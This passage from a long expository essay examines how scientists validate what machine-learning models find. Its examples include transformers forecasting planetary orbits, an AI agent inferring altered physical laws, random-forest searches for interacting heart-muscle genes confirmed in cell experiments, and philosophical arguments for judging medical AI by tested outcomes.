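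But the researchers made the final measurement on the same patients the search had selected, so they tested whether the result carries over to new models but not to new patients. To protect future patients, a hospital would have to recognize the affected group in advance, and the available descriptions only weakly distinguish that group from patients overall. For example, 68% of the selected patients had records of one category of disease in the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% of all patients. The contrast was easier to see in the wildlife photographs, where the selected bobcats were often half hidden or photographed in infrared, while the others stood in the middle of the frame in daylight.

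The cause is also uncertain. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to make accuracy in the two settings negatively correlated, and that shortcuts can do so too. Wrong labels in the new data would have a similar effect, since a better model would more often give the true answer and be marked wrong. One of Salaudeen's results is evidence against wrong labels as the main explanation. Models that combine images and language, which the team did not train on the X-ray collections, showed a correlation of 0.94 on the selected X-rays. Wrong labels should have lowered the scores of the better models in that group too. The reversal therefore probably comes from something that models learn from the original collections, and a shortcut is a plausible explanation because X-rays contain traces of the hospitals that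 took them.

The two results are compatible. A hospital that must pick one model for all its patients can still use accuracy measured elsewhere as a guide if that accuracy is linearly related to accuracy at the hospital. But it can't infer that the chosen model is the best for each kind of patient, or that the model's extra accuracy comes from signs of disease.

### Models as measuring instruments

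Scientists increasingly use a model's output as a measurement, which they then compare across places and years. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, argues that such a model must meet a further condition. Other trainings that are equally valid ways of measuring the same quantity must give about the same reading for the same observation. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are any two such models, $o$ is an observation and $c$ is a context in which the quantity keeps its meaning, then

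$$m_1(o,c)\approx m_2(o,c)$$

must hold for every $o$ and $c$. Žliobaitė calls this measurement stability. Tests of robustness take one model and vary its inputs. This condition holds the observation fixed and varies the model.

To show that the usual tests can miss a failure, Žliobaitė trained two linear models to infer air temperature from chemical sensors. The models used different but overlapping sets of sensors, and the test data came from a later period. They had similar average errors and calibration, and lost similar amounts of accuracy when she added noise to the inputs. Yet the gap between their predictions changed systematically with the true temperature.

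Such a gap can distort a scientific conclusion even when both models are accurate. A thermometer that reads 1° too high at 0° and 1° too low at 20° is as accurate at those temperatures as one with the opposite errors. But the first would measure the difference between a 0° winter and a 20° summer as 18°, and the second as 22°, instead of 20°. If a researcher replaced the first with the second between two 0° winters, the readings would show a false cooling of 2°.

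Žliobaitė recommends training several models, measuring how much they disagree, and preferring a procedure whose models agree, even if they are somewhat less accurate. If the models disagree, their outputs may still be useful for prediction or ranking, but she would not call them measurements.

The demonstration uses only two linear models and one data set, and she chose the sensors so that the models would rely on different clues. She leaves open how much disagreement is too much and how to guarantee statistically that a procedure is stable. She also acknowledges that agreement doesn't ensure accuracy. Models that all rely on the scanner mark will make the same wrong diagnoses.

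## Planetary orbits: accurate forecasts without the law of gravity

In the medical cases, researchers had to infer what a sound model would have learned, because nobody knows every process behind a disease or a hospital's records. In physics, they can generate the data from a known law and compare what the model learned with that law.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did this with the motion of planets. In the 17th century Kepler described orbits as ellipses and could predict them very accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. For a planet of mass $m_1$ at distance $r$ from a star of mass $m_2$, the force is

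$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that forecasts orbits well has also learned what Newton added.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions of the planets and the star at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict each position from the earlier ones. On solar systems kept out of training, the model's $R^2$ was above 0.9999. When it forecast 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

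To look for the mechanism, the researchers tested how the network adapts to new tasks. When a model learns from only a few examples, its predictions for other cases show which features it relies on. In Newtonian mechanics, the relevant features are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, together called the state. The researchers made 100 small tasks in which the right answer was a simple function of the state, retrained a copy of the network on each, and compared the copies' predictions for new orbits. If the network organized orbits by their state, each copy would make similar predictions for orbits in similar states. Instead, the copies often made different predictions for orbits in very similar states, and similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

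### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues also retrained the network to predict the force of gravity. For our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force poorly at the rest. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, they applied symbolic regression to five random samples of the network's predictions. Symbolic regression is a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers.

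| Sample | Formula fitted to the network's predictions, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas don't include distance, so doubling a planet's distance leaves the force unchanged, whereas under Newton's law it reduces the force to a quarter.

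The control was a simple method that had access to the true state and predicted the force from the two most similar known cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions in all five samples, so the search works when the predictions follow the law.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But according to their description, all five samples came from a single retrained network, which applied the same function throughout. If that network's predictions follow no simple formula, a search limited to short formulas will return whichever one happens to fit each sample. The results are therefore good evidence that the retrained network had no general law of gravity, but weaker evidence that it had a separate law for each sample.

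The same researchers found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained on game records chose legal moves nearly every time. When the researchers retrained these networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards were often wrong but had the same legal moves as the real ones. Training a network to predict the next move rewards it only for learning what helps with that prediction.

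### Why the same orbits fit many laws

Suppose a planet circles a star at a distance of 1 unit. A force proportional to $1/r^2$ and one proportional to $1/r^3$ can have the same strength at that distance, in which case both reproduce the orbit exactly. A second planet at a distance of 4 units distinguishes the two laws, because its orbit takes 8 times as long as the first planet's under the $1/r^2$ law and 16 times as long under the $1/r^3$ law. But this works only if the same law must apply to both planets. A network that can use a separate rule for each planet can fit both orbits without any general law, which is a form of underspecification.

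The force also depends on the planet's own mass, which the orbit barely reveals. That mass cancels out of the planet's acceleration, $F/m_1=Gm_2/r^2$, so a planet ten times as heavy follows practically the same path, but the force on it is ten times as large. No model could work out the force from the path alone, so in the larger test Vafa and colleagues supplied two known force values for each system they tested. The masses don't change within a system, so the force there varies only with distance.

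A model can forecast an orbit without computing a force. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on simulated elliptical orbits and varied how many past positions each network could use. They then checked how well a linear formula could recover various quantities from the network's internal values.

| Past positions available | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
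|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network apparently fitted an ellipse and continued along it, as Kepler might have done. With two, it computed something much closer to Newton's force. An approximate equation for the next position shows why two are enough:

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}-(\Delta t)^2\,Gm_2\,\frac{\mathbf r_t}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}.$$

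The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the star's pull over the time step $\Delta t$.

The networks given more past positions made better long-range forecasts, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Held-out accuracy is therefore higher for the network that represents the force less precisely.

To get Newton's force, Liu and colleagues had to build in the assumption from physics that a planet's next position depends only on its immediate past. They also gave every star the same mass. If the masses had varied, as they did in Vafa's data, the network would have needed at least three positions, rather than two, to determine how strongly the star pulls.

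Part of Vafa's result may come simply from how the team encoded positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave the network each interval as a separate label, so it had to learn which intervals are neighbors. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that a linear formula recovered the coordinates from its representations of the labels with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. It would be hard to calculate distances from such imprecise representations. But when Liu and colleagues removed this obstacle in their own networks, the networks first learned Kepler's ellipses, and learned Newton's force only after the team restricted the past positions available to them.

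### Did the test erase the knowledge?

A test can also miss knowledge that a model has. Vafa and colleagues tested their network after retraining it, which changes the network. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment without changing the original network. They fitted only a linear formula to predict the force from the network's internal values. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training range, the formula's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full retraining. A linear formula applied directly to the positions reached 0.45, so the network had added useful information.

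Internò and colleagues blame the narrow data used for retraining, in which every star had the same mass. The retrained network had lost some of its information about speed and distance. Their explanation is plausible for the poor force predictions in our solar system, which has only one star. It is less convincing for the five formulas, because Vafa and colleagues report drawing the star masses in their simulations from 0.5 to 5 times the sun's.

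Retraining can also make a model look better than it was. In a simulation of exploding stars, Internò's networks predicted poorly, and a linear formula fitted to the network before retraining estimated the energy with an average error of 140%. Full retraining cut this error to 18%, presumably by adding information the network had lacked.

The objection refutes any claim that the original network contained no information about gravity, but it doesn't establish that the network used Newton's law to make its forecasts. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted had a $1/r^2$ term plus a leftover term involving the star's mass, whereas in Newton's law the masses multiply. Liu's ellipse-fitting networks also encoded the force, with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. The correlation of 0.91 that Internò and colleagues reported corresponds to an $R^2$ of at most 0.83. The two teams used different data,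 so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a score like Internò's can't distinguish a Newtonian network from a Keplerian one.

### Invented universes

Language models raise a different problem, because they have read about Newton's law and might return it from memory. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) therefore tests an AI agent in invented universes where familiar laws are slightly wrong. In one, gravity weakens with distance as $1/r^{2.3}$ instead of $1/r^2$. The agent, a version of Claude with programming tools, gets a table of observations with neutral variable names and has to report an equation.

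Chauhan tests each equation in two ways. The predictive test runs the equation forward and checks whether it forecasts both the rest of the observed motion and a new motion from a different start. The other test compares the equation with the law that generated the data.

| Setting | Familiar exponent | Altered exponent | Passed the predictive test | Recovered the altered exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
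| Drag | 1 | 1.6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Gravity | 2 | 2.3 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Spring | 1 | 1.3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

In one drag trial, the agent's analysis pointed to an exponent of about 1.54, but it reported the familiar value of 1 because that was simpler. The wrong law still passed, with errors of 0.02 and 0.08 against a limit of 0.10. Drag brings moving objects to rest under either law, so the forecasts tend to converge. In a pendulum trial, the agent reported a law that leaves out how the true force changes in larger swings. Its errors were still below 0.01, so the test motions hardly distinguished it from the true law.

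Orbits have the opposite problem, because a small error elsewhere in the equation can ruin a long forecast even when the exponent is right. In one gravity trial, the agent noticed that the planet's closest approach to the star shifted from one orbit to the next, which rules out an exponent of 2, and it arrived at about 2.30. If an agent had the exponent exactly right but the strength of the force 1% too high, a planet that should move in a circle would go around about 3% too fast and be some 30° ahead of its true position after three orbits. Chauhan considers errors of this kind a plausible explanation for the failed forecasts, but hasn't confirmed it.

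These are very small samples from one agent. Chauhan had attempted only 23 of 60 planned trials, and only two of the completed ones used the familiar laws. The results therefore can't show how often such failures occur, or whether the agent's memory of textbook physics causes them. But a few clear cases are enough to show that a correct law can predict poorly and a wrong law can predict well. A prediction threshold like the one in PCS would have discarded three correct gravity laws and kept four wrong drag laws.

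### The ideal gas law

One can also object that a good model doesn't have to describe the mechanism. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) gives the example of the ideal gas law, $PV=nRT$, which relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature. The law predicts well even when someone intervenes. For example, it predicts that the pressure doubles if you halve the volume of a sealed container and keep the temperature constant. Yet it leaves out the molecules whose collisions with the walls produce the pressure.

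This is a good reason not to demand the deepest explanation. Newton's law also gives the strength of gravity without explaining why masses attract each other. But the gas law correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the system, and forecasts of undisturbed orbits don't test whether a model can do the same. If a collision knocked a planet off course, a method that continued the old ellipse would be wrong until it had enough data from the new orbit. With Newton's law, we could predict the new orbit from only the masses and the planet's new position and velocity. Liu and colleagues speculate that models that have learned the force will cope better with unfamiliar situations.

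### Identifying structure

In the June paper *Position*, McCormick (2026) asks what else researchers need before they can claim to have found a mechanism. Let $P_X$ be the distribution of everything they measure, and $\mathcal M(P_X)$ the set of all mechanisms that would produce it. A question $q$ about the mechanism has an identified answer if $q(M)$ is the same for every $M$ in that set. Orbits alone do not identify the force on a planet, because planets of many different masses would follow nearly the same path.

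Suppose two mechanisms in the set give different answers. The data look the same under both, so a method has the same chance of giving each answer whichever mechanism is real. Those two chances add up to at most 1, so the method is wrong at least half the time under at least one of the mechanisms, even with more data of the same kind.

Researchers can narrow the set of explanations with what McCormick calls identifying structure. This combines assumptions about the mechanism, assumptions about how it produces the measurements, and data that distinguish the remaining explanations, such as data from experiments or new settings. Liu's restriction to the immediate past is an assumption about the mechanism.

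McCormick illustrates the idea with Mendel's peas. When Mendel crossed plants that carried both versions of two traits, the four combinations appeared in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Two weighted coins, each giving the dominant trait three times in four, produce the same ratio without any inheritance. But for crossing the same plants with wrinkled green ones, Mendel's rule predicts equal numbers of all four combinations, while the coins still give 9:3:3:1.

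In a simulation, McCormick trained 60 neural networks that differed only in their random seeds and compared their predictions for this second cross. Among the networks with nearly the best test scores, the average disagreement was 0.095 when they were trained on only the first cross and 0.029 when the data also included other crosses, labeled by type. The improvement is unsurprising because the added data included the second cross, but it shows the value of choosing data that distinguish between the explanations.

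McCormick asks anyone who claims to have found a mechanism to do at least one of three things: state the identifying structure and what it leaves open, run a test that distinguishes between the rival explanations, or report all the explanations that survive. A full statement of the claim should also name a result that would refute it. McCormick accepts that partial evidence is useful and that simplicity can be a good guide, but treats a preference for simplicity as an assumption that must also be declared. Chauhan's drag trial shows the risk of this preference, since the agent chose the simpler law and was wrong.

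McCormick says two findings together would weaken the position. Researchers would have to demonstrate a class of problems, with many indirect measurements and no experiments, in which declared assumptions about the observations are enough to distinguish mechanisms reliably or put tight bounds on them. Systems built on language models would also have to report those limits, and what could refute their claims, instead of giving a single explanation. The first condition is an odd test of the position, because assumptions strong enough to separate the mechanisms would be a form of identifying structure. The second is easier to test, by giving such systems problems where the explanations that remain possible are known and checking whether the systems report all of them.

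## Heart muscle genes: a weak predictor whose findings held up in experiments

Some of the correct gravity laws in Chauhan's invented universes forecast poorly because of small errors elsewhere in the equation. In genetics, a model can predict poorly simply because the causes it is meant to identify have real but small effects, and many other things affect the outcome.

In *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy* (2025), Qianru Wang, Euan Ashley and colleagues at Stanford worked with Bin Yu, using the PCS procedure to look for pairs of genes that jointly affect how thick the heart muscle grows. Their model could barely tell people with heavy hearts from people with light ones. But when they silenced the genes it had identified, heart cells shrank.

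Geneticists usually test one variant (a small difference in the DNA) at a time and assume that the effects add up. Epistasis is the situation in which the effect of one gene depends on another. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 when a change to the first or second gene is present and 0 when it is absent, the outcome is

$$y=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\beta_{12}x_1x_2.$$

When the effects simply add up, $\beta_{12}$ is zero. The Stanford team wanted to find pairs for which it isn't.

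### How an iterative random forest finds features that act together

A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person carries a certain variant. The questions that lead to a case's prediction form its decision path. If an outcome requires both A and B, a tree that predicts it well tends to test both on the same path. But a forest has hundreds of trees, and when there are thousands of features, most paths also include questions about irrelevant features.

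In *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*, Basu, Kumbier and colleagues (2017) deal with the irrelevant features by growing several forests in a row. An ordinary forest picks the candidate features for each question at random, with equal chances. The iterative version measures how much each feature helped to separate the classes in one forest, then makes the helpful ones more likely to be picked in the next.

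The method then searches the last forest for features that recur together. It lists the features on each case's path, picks several cases of the same class at random, and keeps only the features that appear in all their lists. Suppose one pair of features appears on 80% of the paths and another on 20%. If the method compares five lists at a time, the first pair will be in all five about 33% of the time, and the second about 0.03% of the time. After 500 comparisons, the first pair will have turned up about 160 times and the second probably not at all. Because the search doesn't go through every possible combination, looking for groups of five takes little more computation than looking for pairs.

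Finally, the method refits the last forest and reruns the search on random resamples of the data. A group's stability score is the share of resamples in which the search finds it.

### Fruit flies and the 80% figure

Basu and colleagues tried this on 7,809 stretches of fruit fly DNA, about 10% of which switch on genes in the early embryo. The features included how strongly each of 23 gene-controlling proteins binds to each stretch. On the held-out stretches, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.5, versus about 0.1 for guessing.

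Held-out accuracy was 0.5 for the first forest and for all four reweighted ones. But the first forest yielded no group of three features with a stability score above 0.5, while the fifth yielded nine. Held-out accuracy alone would not have shown that the reweighting made a difference.

Twenty pairs of proteins had a stability score above 0.5, and Basu and colleagues found that earlier experiments had already reported 16 of them as physical interactions. Yu and Kumbier cite this 80% in support of the method. But the standard was fairly loose, because a pair could count without the two proteins touching. It was enough that one protein regulates the other's gene, or that earlier work had linked the binding of both to higher activity in other genes. Six of the 16 pairs include a protein called Zelda, which seems to help other proteins bind to DNA and so may have many partners.

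The 80% figure should also be compared with the share of randomly chosen pairs that would meet the standard. The 23 proteins form 253 pairs and belong to one of the best-studied systems in biology. If half of the other 233 pairs would also meet the standard, 80% is a modest improvement on picking pairs at random, but if only a tenth would, it is a very good result.

Two features that each matter separately can also recur together on paths, so recurring together doesn't establish epistasis. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish additive from non-additive effects. *Refining interaction search through signed iterative Random Forests* (Kumbier, Basu and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version that also records whether each path requires a high or a low value of the feature. This version can therefore separate "both proteins high" from "one high and one low",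 which call for different experiments. On the fly data it recovered 15 of the 20 earlier pairs, and in a second test it found all 11 reported links in a network of fly genes.

### From 15 million variants to three gene pairs

The Stanford team adapted the signed version to data with a very weak signal. They used data from 29,661 unrelated White British volunteers in the UK Biobank who had both genetic data and MRI scans of the heart. A neural network outlined the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, in each scan. The team calculated the mass of the ventricle's muscle from these outlines and divided it by the person's body surface area. They put 15,000 people in the training set, 5,000 in a validation set and the rest in a test set.

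The team first reduced about 15 million variants to 1,405. They used two standard programs to test each variant on its own for an association with heart mass, and kept the top 1,000 from each program. Many variants were on both lists. Even 1,405 variants form nearly a million pairs and 461 million groups of three.

Next they turned heart mass into a yes-or-no outcome by comparing the heaviest 15% of hearts with the lightest 15% and leaving out everyone in between. Because the cutoff was arbitrary, they repeated this with the top and bottom 20% and 25%. They set separate cutoffs for men and women.

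The third step was to check how well the forest predicted. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on heavy hearts and on light ones, was about 55%, and its AUROC was 0.58. The team compared it with seven other methods, including logistic regression, an ordinary random forest, a small neural network and a conventional genetic risk score. The forest scored best on every measure, except that one other method had higher accuracy in the 15% comparison. Because the forest did better than guessing and no worse overall than the alternatives, the team went on to interpret it.

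The last step was the stability ranking. Individual variants were too unstable to rank, since neighboring variants are inherited together and can replace each other in the trees. The team therefore grouped them by the nearest gene. For a pair of genes $G$ and a person $i$, they calculated

$$s(G,i)=\frac{\text{number of trees whose path for } i \text{ uses variants from both genes}}{\text{number of trees}}.$$

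They then shuffled the "heavy" and "light" labels 10,000 times to test whether this score differed between the groups by more than chance would explain. A pair had to appear in more than half of 50 resamples, pass two further stability checks, and have a p-value below 0.1 in all three comparisons. The comparisons overlap heavily, since everyone in the 15% groups is also in the 20% and 25% groups. Passing all three shows that a pair's result doesn't depend on the cutoff, but it is much weaker evidence than passing in three separate studies.

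Three pairs passed, all of which included CCDC141, a little-studied gene. The top-ranked partner was IGF1R, which regulates the heart's growth and metabolism. The others were TTN, a well-known heart disease gene, and a stretch of DNA near the gene TNKS. None of the variants near IGF1R had reached significance in the single-variant tests. The three pairs still passed when the team left out 7,371 people with high blood pressure, which often accompanies a thickened heart, so blood pressure probably isn't the whole explanation.

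### What a score of 55% rules out

Kapoor and Narayanan list using test cases to choose features as a kind of leakage. With 15 million variants, it could easily have produced a score of 55% without any real signal. The team avoided this by running the single-variant tests only on the 15,000 training people. However, they used the validation set to choose whether to keep 500, 1,000 or 2,000 variants from each program, and the 55% comes from that same set. Choosing the best of these settings might have raised the score by a percentage point or so.

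The score is still clearly better than chance. In the 20% comparison, about 2,000 of the 5,000 validation people are in the heavy or light group. The standard error of the accuracy is therefore about 1.1 percentage points, so 55% is between four and five standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing.

Even this weak check ruled out two earlier analyses. The team first tried to predict who had been diagnosed with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart, but they dropped that outcome because no method reached a balanced accuracy above 50%. They then tried to predict heart mass as a number, and every model did slightly worse than guessing the average for everyone. Only the comparison of extremes passed. Changing the outcome until a model passes makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, but not by enough to explain a gap of more than four standard errors.

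A real cause can also produce a score this low. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 people carry a combination of variants that raises the chance of being in the heavy group from about 50% to 60%. Then 120 carriers have heavy hearts and 80 have light ones. A rule that labels all the carriers heavy and everyone else light correctly classifies 12% of the heavy hearts and 92% of the light ones, for a balanced accuracy of 52%. A threshold of, say, 70% would have excluded this real effect.

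The more serious limitation is that the prediction check tested something much broader than the finding. It scored a forest built on 1,405 variants, which could have passed using only the variants' separate effects. Among people who had the relevant combination for a pair, the share with heavy hearts was close to one half. The check therefore supports the claim that some of the 1,405 variants are related to heart mass, but it provides almost no evidence about whether CCDC141 interacts with IGF1R.

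### Silencing the genes in heart cells

In *Behind the Science*, an article from Stanford's medical school, Ashley told Kay (2026) that the only way to show causality was to "go into cells and actually manipulate those genes." The team grew heart muscle cells from stem cells. Some came from a 45-year-old woman with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and carried a mutation in the gene MYH7 that causes the disease. Others were healthy cells for comparison.

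To silence a gene, the researchers gave cells short pieces of RNA that stop them from using it. They silenced CCDC141, IGF1R and TTN separately, and also CCDC141 together with each of the other two. Control cells received scrambled RNA that targets no gene. Two days later the team pumped the cells through a spiral channel that separates large cells from small ones, filmed them at 700 frames a second, and used a program to trace each cell's outline and calculate its diameter.

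| Silenced genes | Change in median diameter, healthy cells | Change in median diameter, diseased cells |
|---|---|---|
| CCDC141 | none | −3.2% |
| IGF1R | −6.6% | −5.3% |
| CCDC141 and IGF1R | −9.3% | −8.5% |
| CCDC141 and TTN | −5.8% | −3.3% |

If the cells were spheres, a diameter 8.5% smaller would mean about 23% less volume. This is a substantial effect and good evidence that these genes help control heart cell size.

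The evidence that CCDC141 and IGF1R interact is less consistent. In healthy cells, silencing CCDC141 alone had no effect on cell diameter, and silencing IGF1R alone reduced it by 6.6%. Silencing both reduced it by 9.3%, which is 2.7 points more than the two separate effects combined. That difference is well beyond the reported errors of about half a point on each figure, so the effect of CCDC141 seems to depend on IGF1R.

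In diseased cells, the separate effects of 3.2% and 5.3% add up to 8.5%, the same as the effect of silencing both genes. These medians show no interaction. The team nevertheless reports a non-additive effect in both kinds of cell, with a p-value below 0.0001. This comes from a regression like the equation for $y$, fitted to the median diameter, with a separate adjustment for each batch of cells. The regression also left out batches in which the silencing had worked poorly, so its estimates may differ from the table. But the result in diseased cells deserves less confidence than the one in healthy cells, because it depends on which batches the analyst includes.

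The team also reports a non-additive effect for CCDC141 and TTN, but in opposite directions in the two kinds of cell. In diseased cells, silencing both genes worked about as well as silencing CCDC141 alone. If an interaction in either direction would have counted as confirmation, the test was easier to pass than one that required a predicted direction.

The p-values are very small partly because each condition included about 13,000 to 52,000 cells. Those cells came from only two to four batches, and the diseased ones came from a single patient. Measuring more of her cells can't show whether another patient's cells would respond the same way.

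The experiment supports the top-ranked pair fairly well in healthy cells and less clearly in diseased ones. Support for the pair with TTN is mixed. The results don't include the third pair, CCDC141 and the stretch near TNKS, so it remains a prediction.

### Which part carries the evidence?

The evidence that the genes affect cell size comes entirely from the experiment, and it would be just as strong if the team had picked the genes at random. The stability ranking matters for a different claim, that PCS helps scientists choose experiments that succeed.

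To test that claim, the team would have had to silence some pairs that the method ranked low. Suppose 70% of all pairs of heart genes would show a non-additive effect in this experiment. Two pairs chosen at random would then both show one about half the time, so the team's result would be little evidence that the ranking works. If only 10% of pairs would show the effect, two random pairs would both show it 1% of the time. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Biologists also already knew that IGF1R plays a role in the heart's growth and TTN in heart disease, so they might have expected silencing these genes to change the size of heart cells.

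The team did compare high-ranked and low-ranked genes using existing data. In tissue from 136 healthy human hearts, the activity of CCDC141 rose and fell with that of genes linked to the other two locations more closely than in most pairs of genes. These correlations were weaker in 177 failing hearts. These results fit the idea that the genes work together, but genes can also be active together because something else controls them.

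The forest identified variants in people's DNA, but the experiment silenced whole genes, and a variant near a gene doesn't necessarily act through that gene. About 82% of the variants the team linked to the IGF1R location are associated with how active IGF1R is, so it is reasonable to assume that they act through it. For CCDC141 the figure is only 14%, and more than half of the variants at that location are in physical contact with TTN in the folded DNA. Some of the apparent effect of CCDC141 could therefore be an effect of TTN. The experiment can show that the two genes interact in a cell without showing that the variants interact in a person. To test the variants directly, researchers could edit them into heart cells in all four combinations and measure the cells again.

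### Phantom interactions

Two variants can also appear to interact when neither has any effect. *Imperfect Linkage Disequilibrium Generates Phantom Epistasis (& Perils of Big Data)* (de los Campos, Sorensen and Toro, 2019) shows how this happens when both are imperfectly correlated with a third, unmeasured variant. In the simplest case, the unmeasured variant makes the heart heavier, and people have it if and only if they carry both A and B. People with only A or only B then have ordinary hearts, and people with both have heavy ones, so A and B appear to interact perfectly even though only the unmeasured variant affects heart weight.

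This is a confounder, and like the scanner mark it would survive resampling. It is especially worrying for CCDC141 and TTN, which are neighbors on the chromosome. The team replies that no two of the variants it selected are strongly correlated, meaning that their squared correlation is below 0.6. That still allows a correlation of up to 0.77, and the phantom effect arises when correlations are imperfect. The team also found that the interacting variants at the two genes lay farther apart than would be expected by chance, which is stronger evidence against a phantom effect but does not rule one out. According to *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies*, the best available remedy is to account carefully for the separate effects that researchers can observe, and even that may not be enough.

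CCDC141 and IGF1R are on different chromosomes, so they are much less likely to share a hidden neighbor. This pair also had the highest rank and the clearest laboratory result, which makes it the study's strongest finding.

### Replication

No independent team seems to have repeated the genetic analysis or the cell experiments, or to have published a detailed criticism of them. Kay reports plans to refine the algorithm and apply it to other diseases, such as cancer. The Stanford team says a formal genetic replication wasn't feasible because the UK Biobank was the only large collection with both heart scans and genetic data. An earlier search, *Clinical and genetic associations of deep learning-derived cardiac magnetic resonance-based left ventricular mass*, linked 12 locations, including TTN, to heart mass. But its 43,230 participants came from the same biobank, and it tested variants one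 at a time.

Larger studies suggest that interactions strong enough to detect are uncommon. *A biobank-scale test of marginal epistasis reveals genome-wide signals of polygenic interaction effects* tested whether a variant interacts with the rest of the genome, using 291,273 people, nearly ten times as many as the heart study. Across 53 traits it found 21 signals, five of which disappeared once the researchers removed the separate effects of neighboring variants. *Interactions with polygenic background impact quantitative traits in the UK Biobank* (Ferreira, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested each variant against a combined score of many others and found 144 interactions affecting 52 of 97 traits. A method that looks for specific pairs can find interactions that these methods miss, so neither result contradicts the heart study. But they make it more surprising that a study of fewer than 30,000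 people found three, which makes an outside test more valuable.

Such a test may not need heart scans. In the earlier search, a genetic score for heart mass also predicted which patients in a separate American hospital group would later receive an implanted defibrillator. Researchers could similarly check whether people who carry both the CCDC141 and IGF1R variants develop more heart disease than expected from each variant's separate effect, although effects this small would require very many patients.

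## Breast screening: evidence of benefit without a known mechanism

The Stanford team used an experiment to test what its model had found. Researchers can also test a model as a tool, by using it for some patients and not others and comparing their outcomes. They can run such a trial without knowing how the model works, and some philosophers argue that medicine shouldn't require that knowledge.

### Treatments that worked before anyone could explain them

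The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that people expect experts to explain their advice because experts in some fields can. Engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they know nearly all the forces that act on it. Doctors know far less about the body. They prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century before anyone understood how it works, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, although why it works remains uncertain.

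Treatments based on plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed cancer and died at higher rates than the comparison group.

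London concludes that tested results should count for more than explanations wherever knowledge of causes is incomplete. A hospital that chooses a simpler but less accurate model will miss some diagnoses for the sake of an explanation that may be wrong. Doctors' judgment is also hard to inspect, and the reasons they give afterwards may not be the actual reasons for their decisions.

London wants hospitals to restrict each model to the task it was tested for and to compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure outcomes that matter to patients, so he is not defending held-out accuracy. He takes the asthma error in the pneumonia model as a reason to restrict models in this way rather than to demand interpretable ones.

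London is right about which evidence should settle the matter, but explanations can also reveal errors early. The pneumonia researchers found the asthma error by reading a set of rules, whereas in a trial that sent patients home on the model's advice, researchers would have discovered it only after patients died.

The comparison with aspirin also makes most medical AI look better supported than it is. Genin and Grote (2021) observed in *Randomised Controlled Trials in Medical AI* that only a handful of randomized trials existed. Most studies were retrospective, took place outside the clinic, and measured substitutes for the outcomes that matter.

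### Computational reliabilism

London's argument resembles process reliabilism, a theory of knowledge in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman illustrated the idea with an espresso machine. A good cup today makes another good cup likely tomorrow only if it came from a reliable machine, since a bad machine can produce a good cup by luck.

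Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this to computer simulations, which take far too many steps for a person to check. Under their version, computational reliabilism, researchers may believe a result if a reliable simulation produced it. They name four grounds for calling a simulation reliable:

- The program solves its equations correctly and its results match measurements.
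- Models built in different ways give the same result, a requirement close to stability in PCS.
- The methods behind it have a good track record.
- Experts in the subject endorse it.

Durán and Jongsma extended the theory to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They argue that making a model transparent can't replace showing that it is reliable. If a second program explains a diagnosis by highlighting part of an image, the doctor needs a reason to trust that program too, and it may be just as hard to inspect as the first.

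Reliability in this sense requires more than a high score. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) discusses a 2016 network that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals with an AUROC of 0.95. When its makers retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, and they took this as evidence against overfitting. But who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network's only input was photographs of faces. Durán therefore also asks whether a model fits established knowledge of its subject, and whether it has survived debate and replication.

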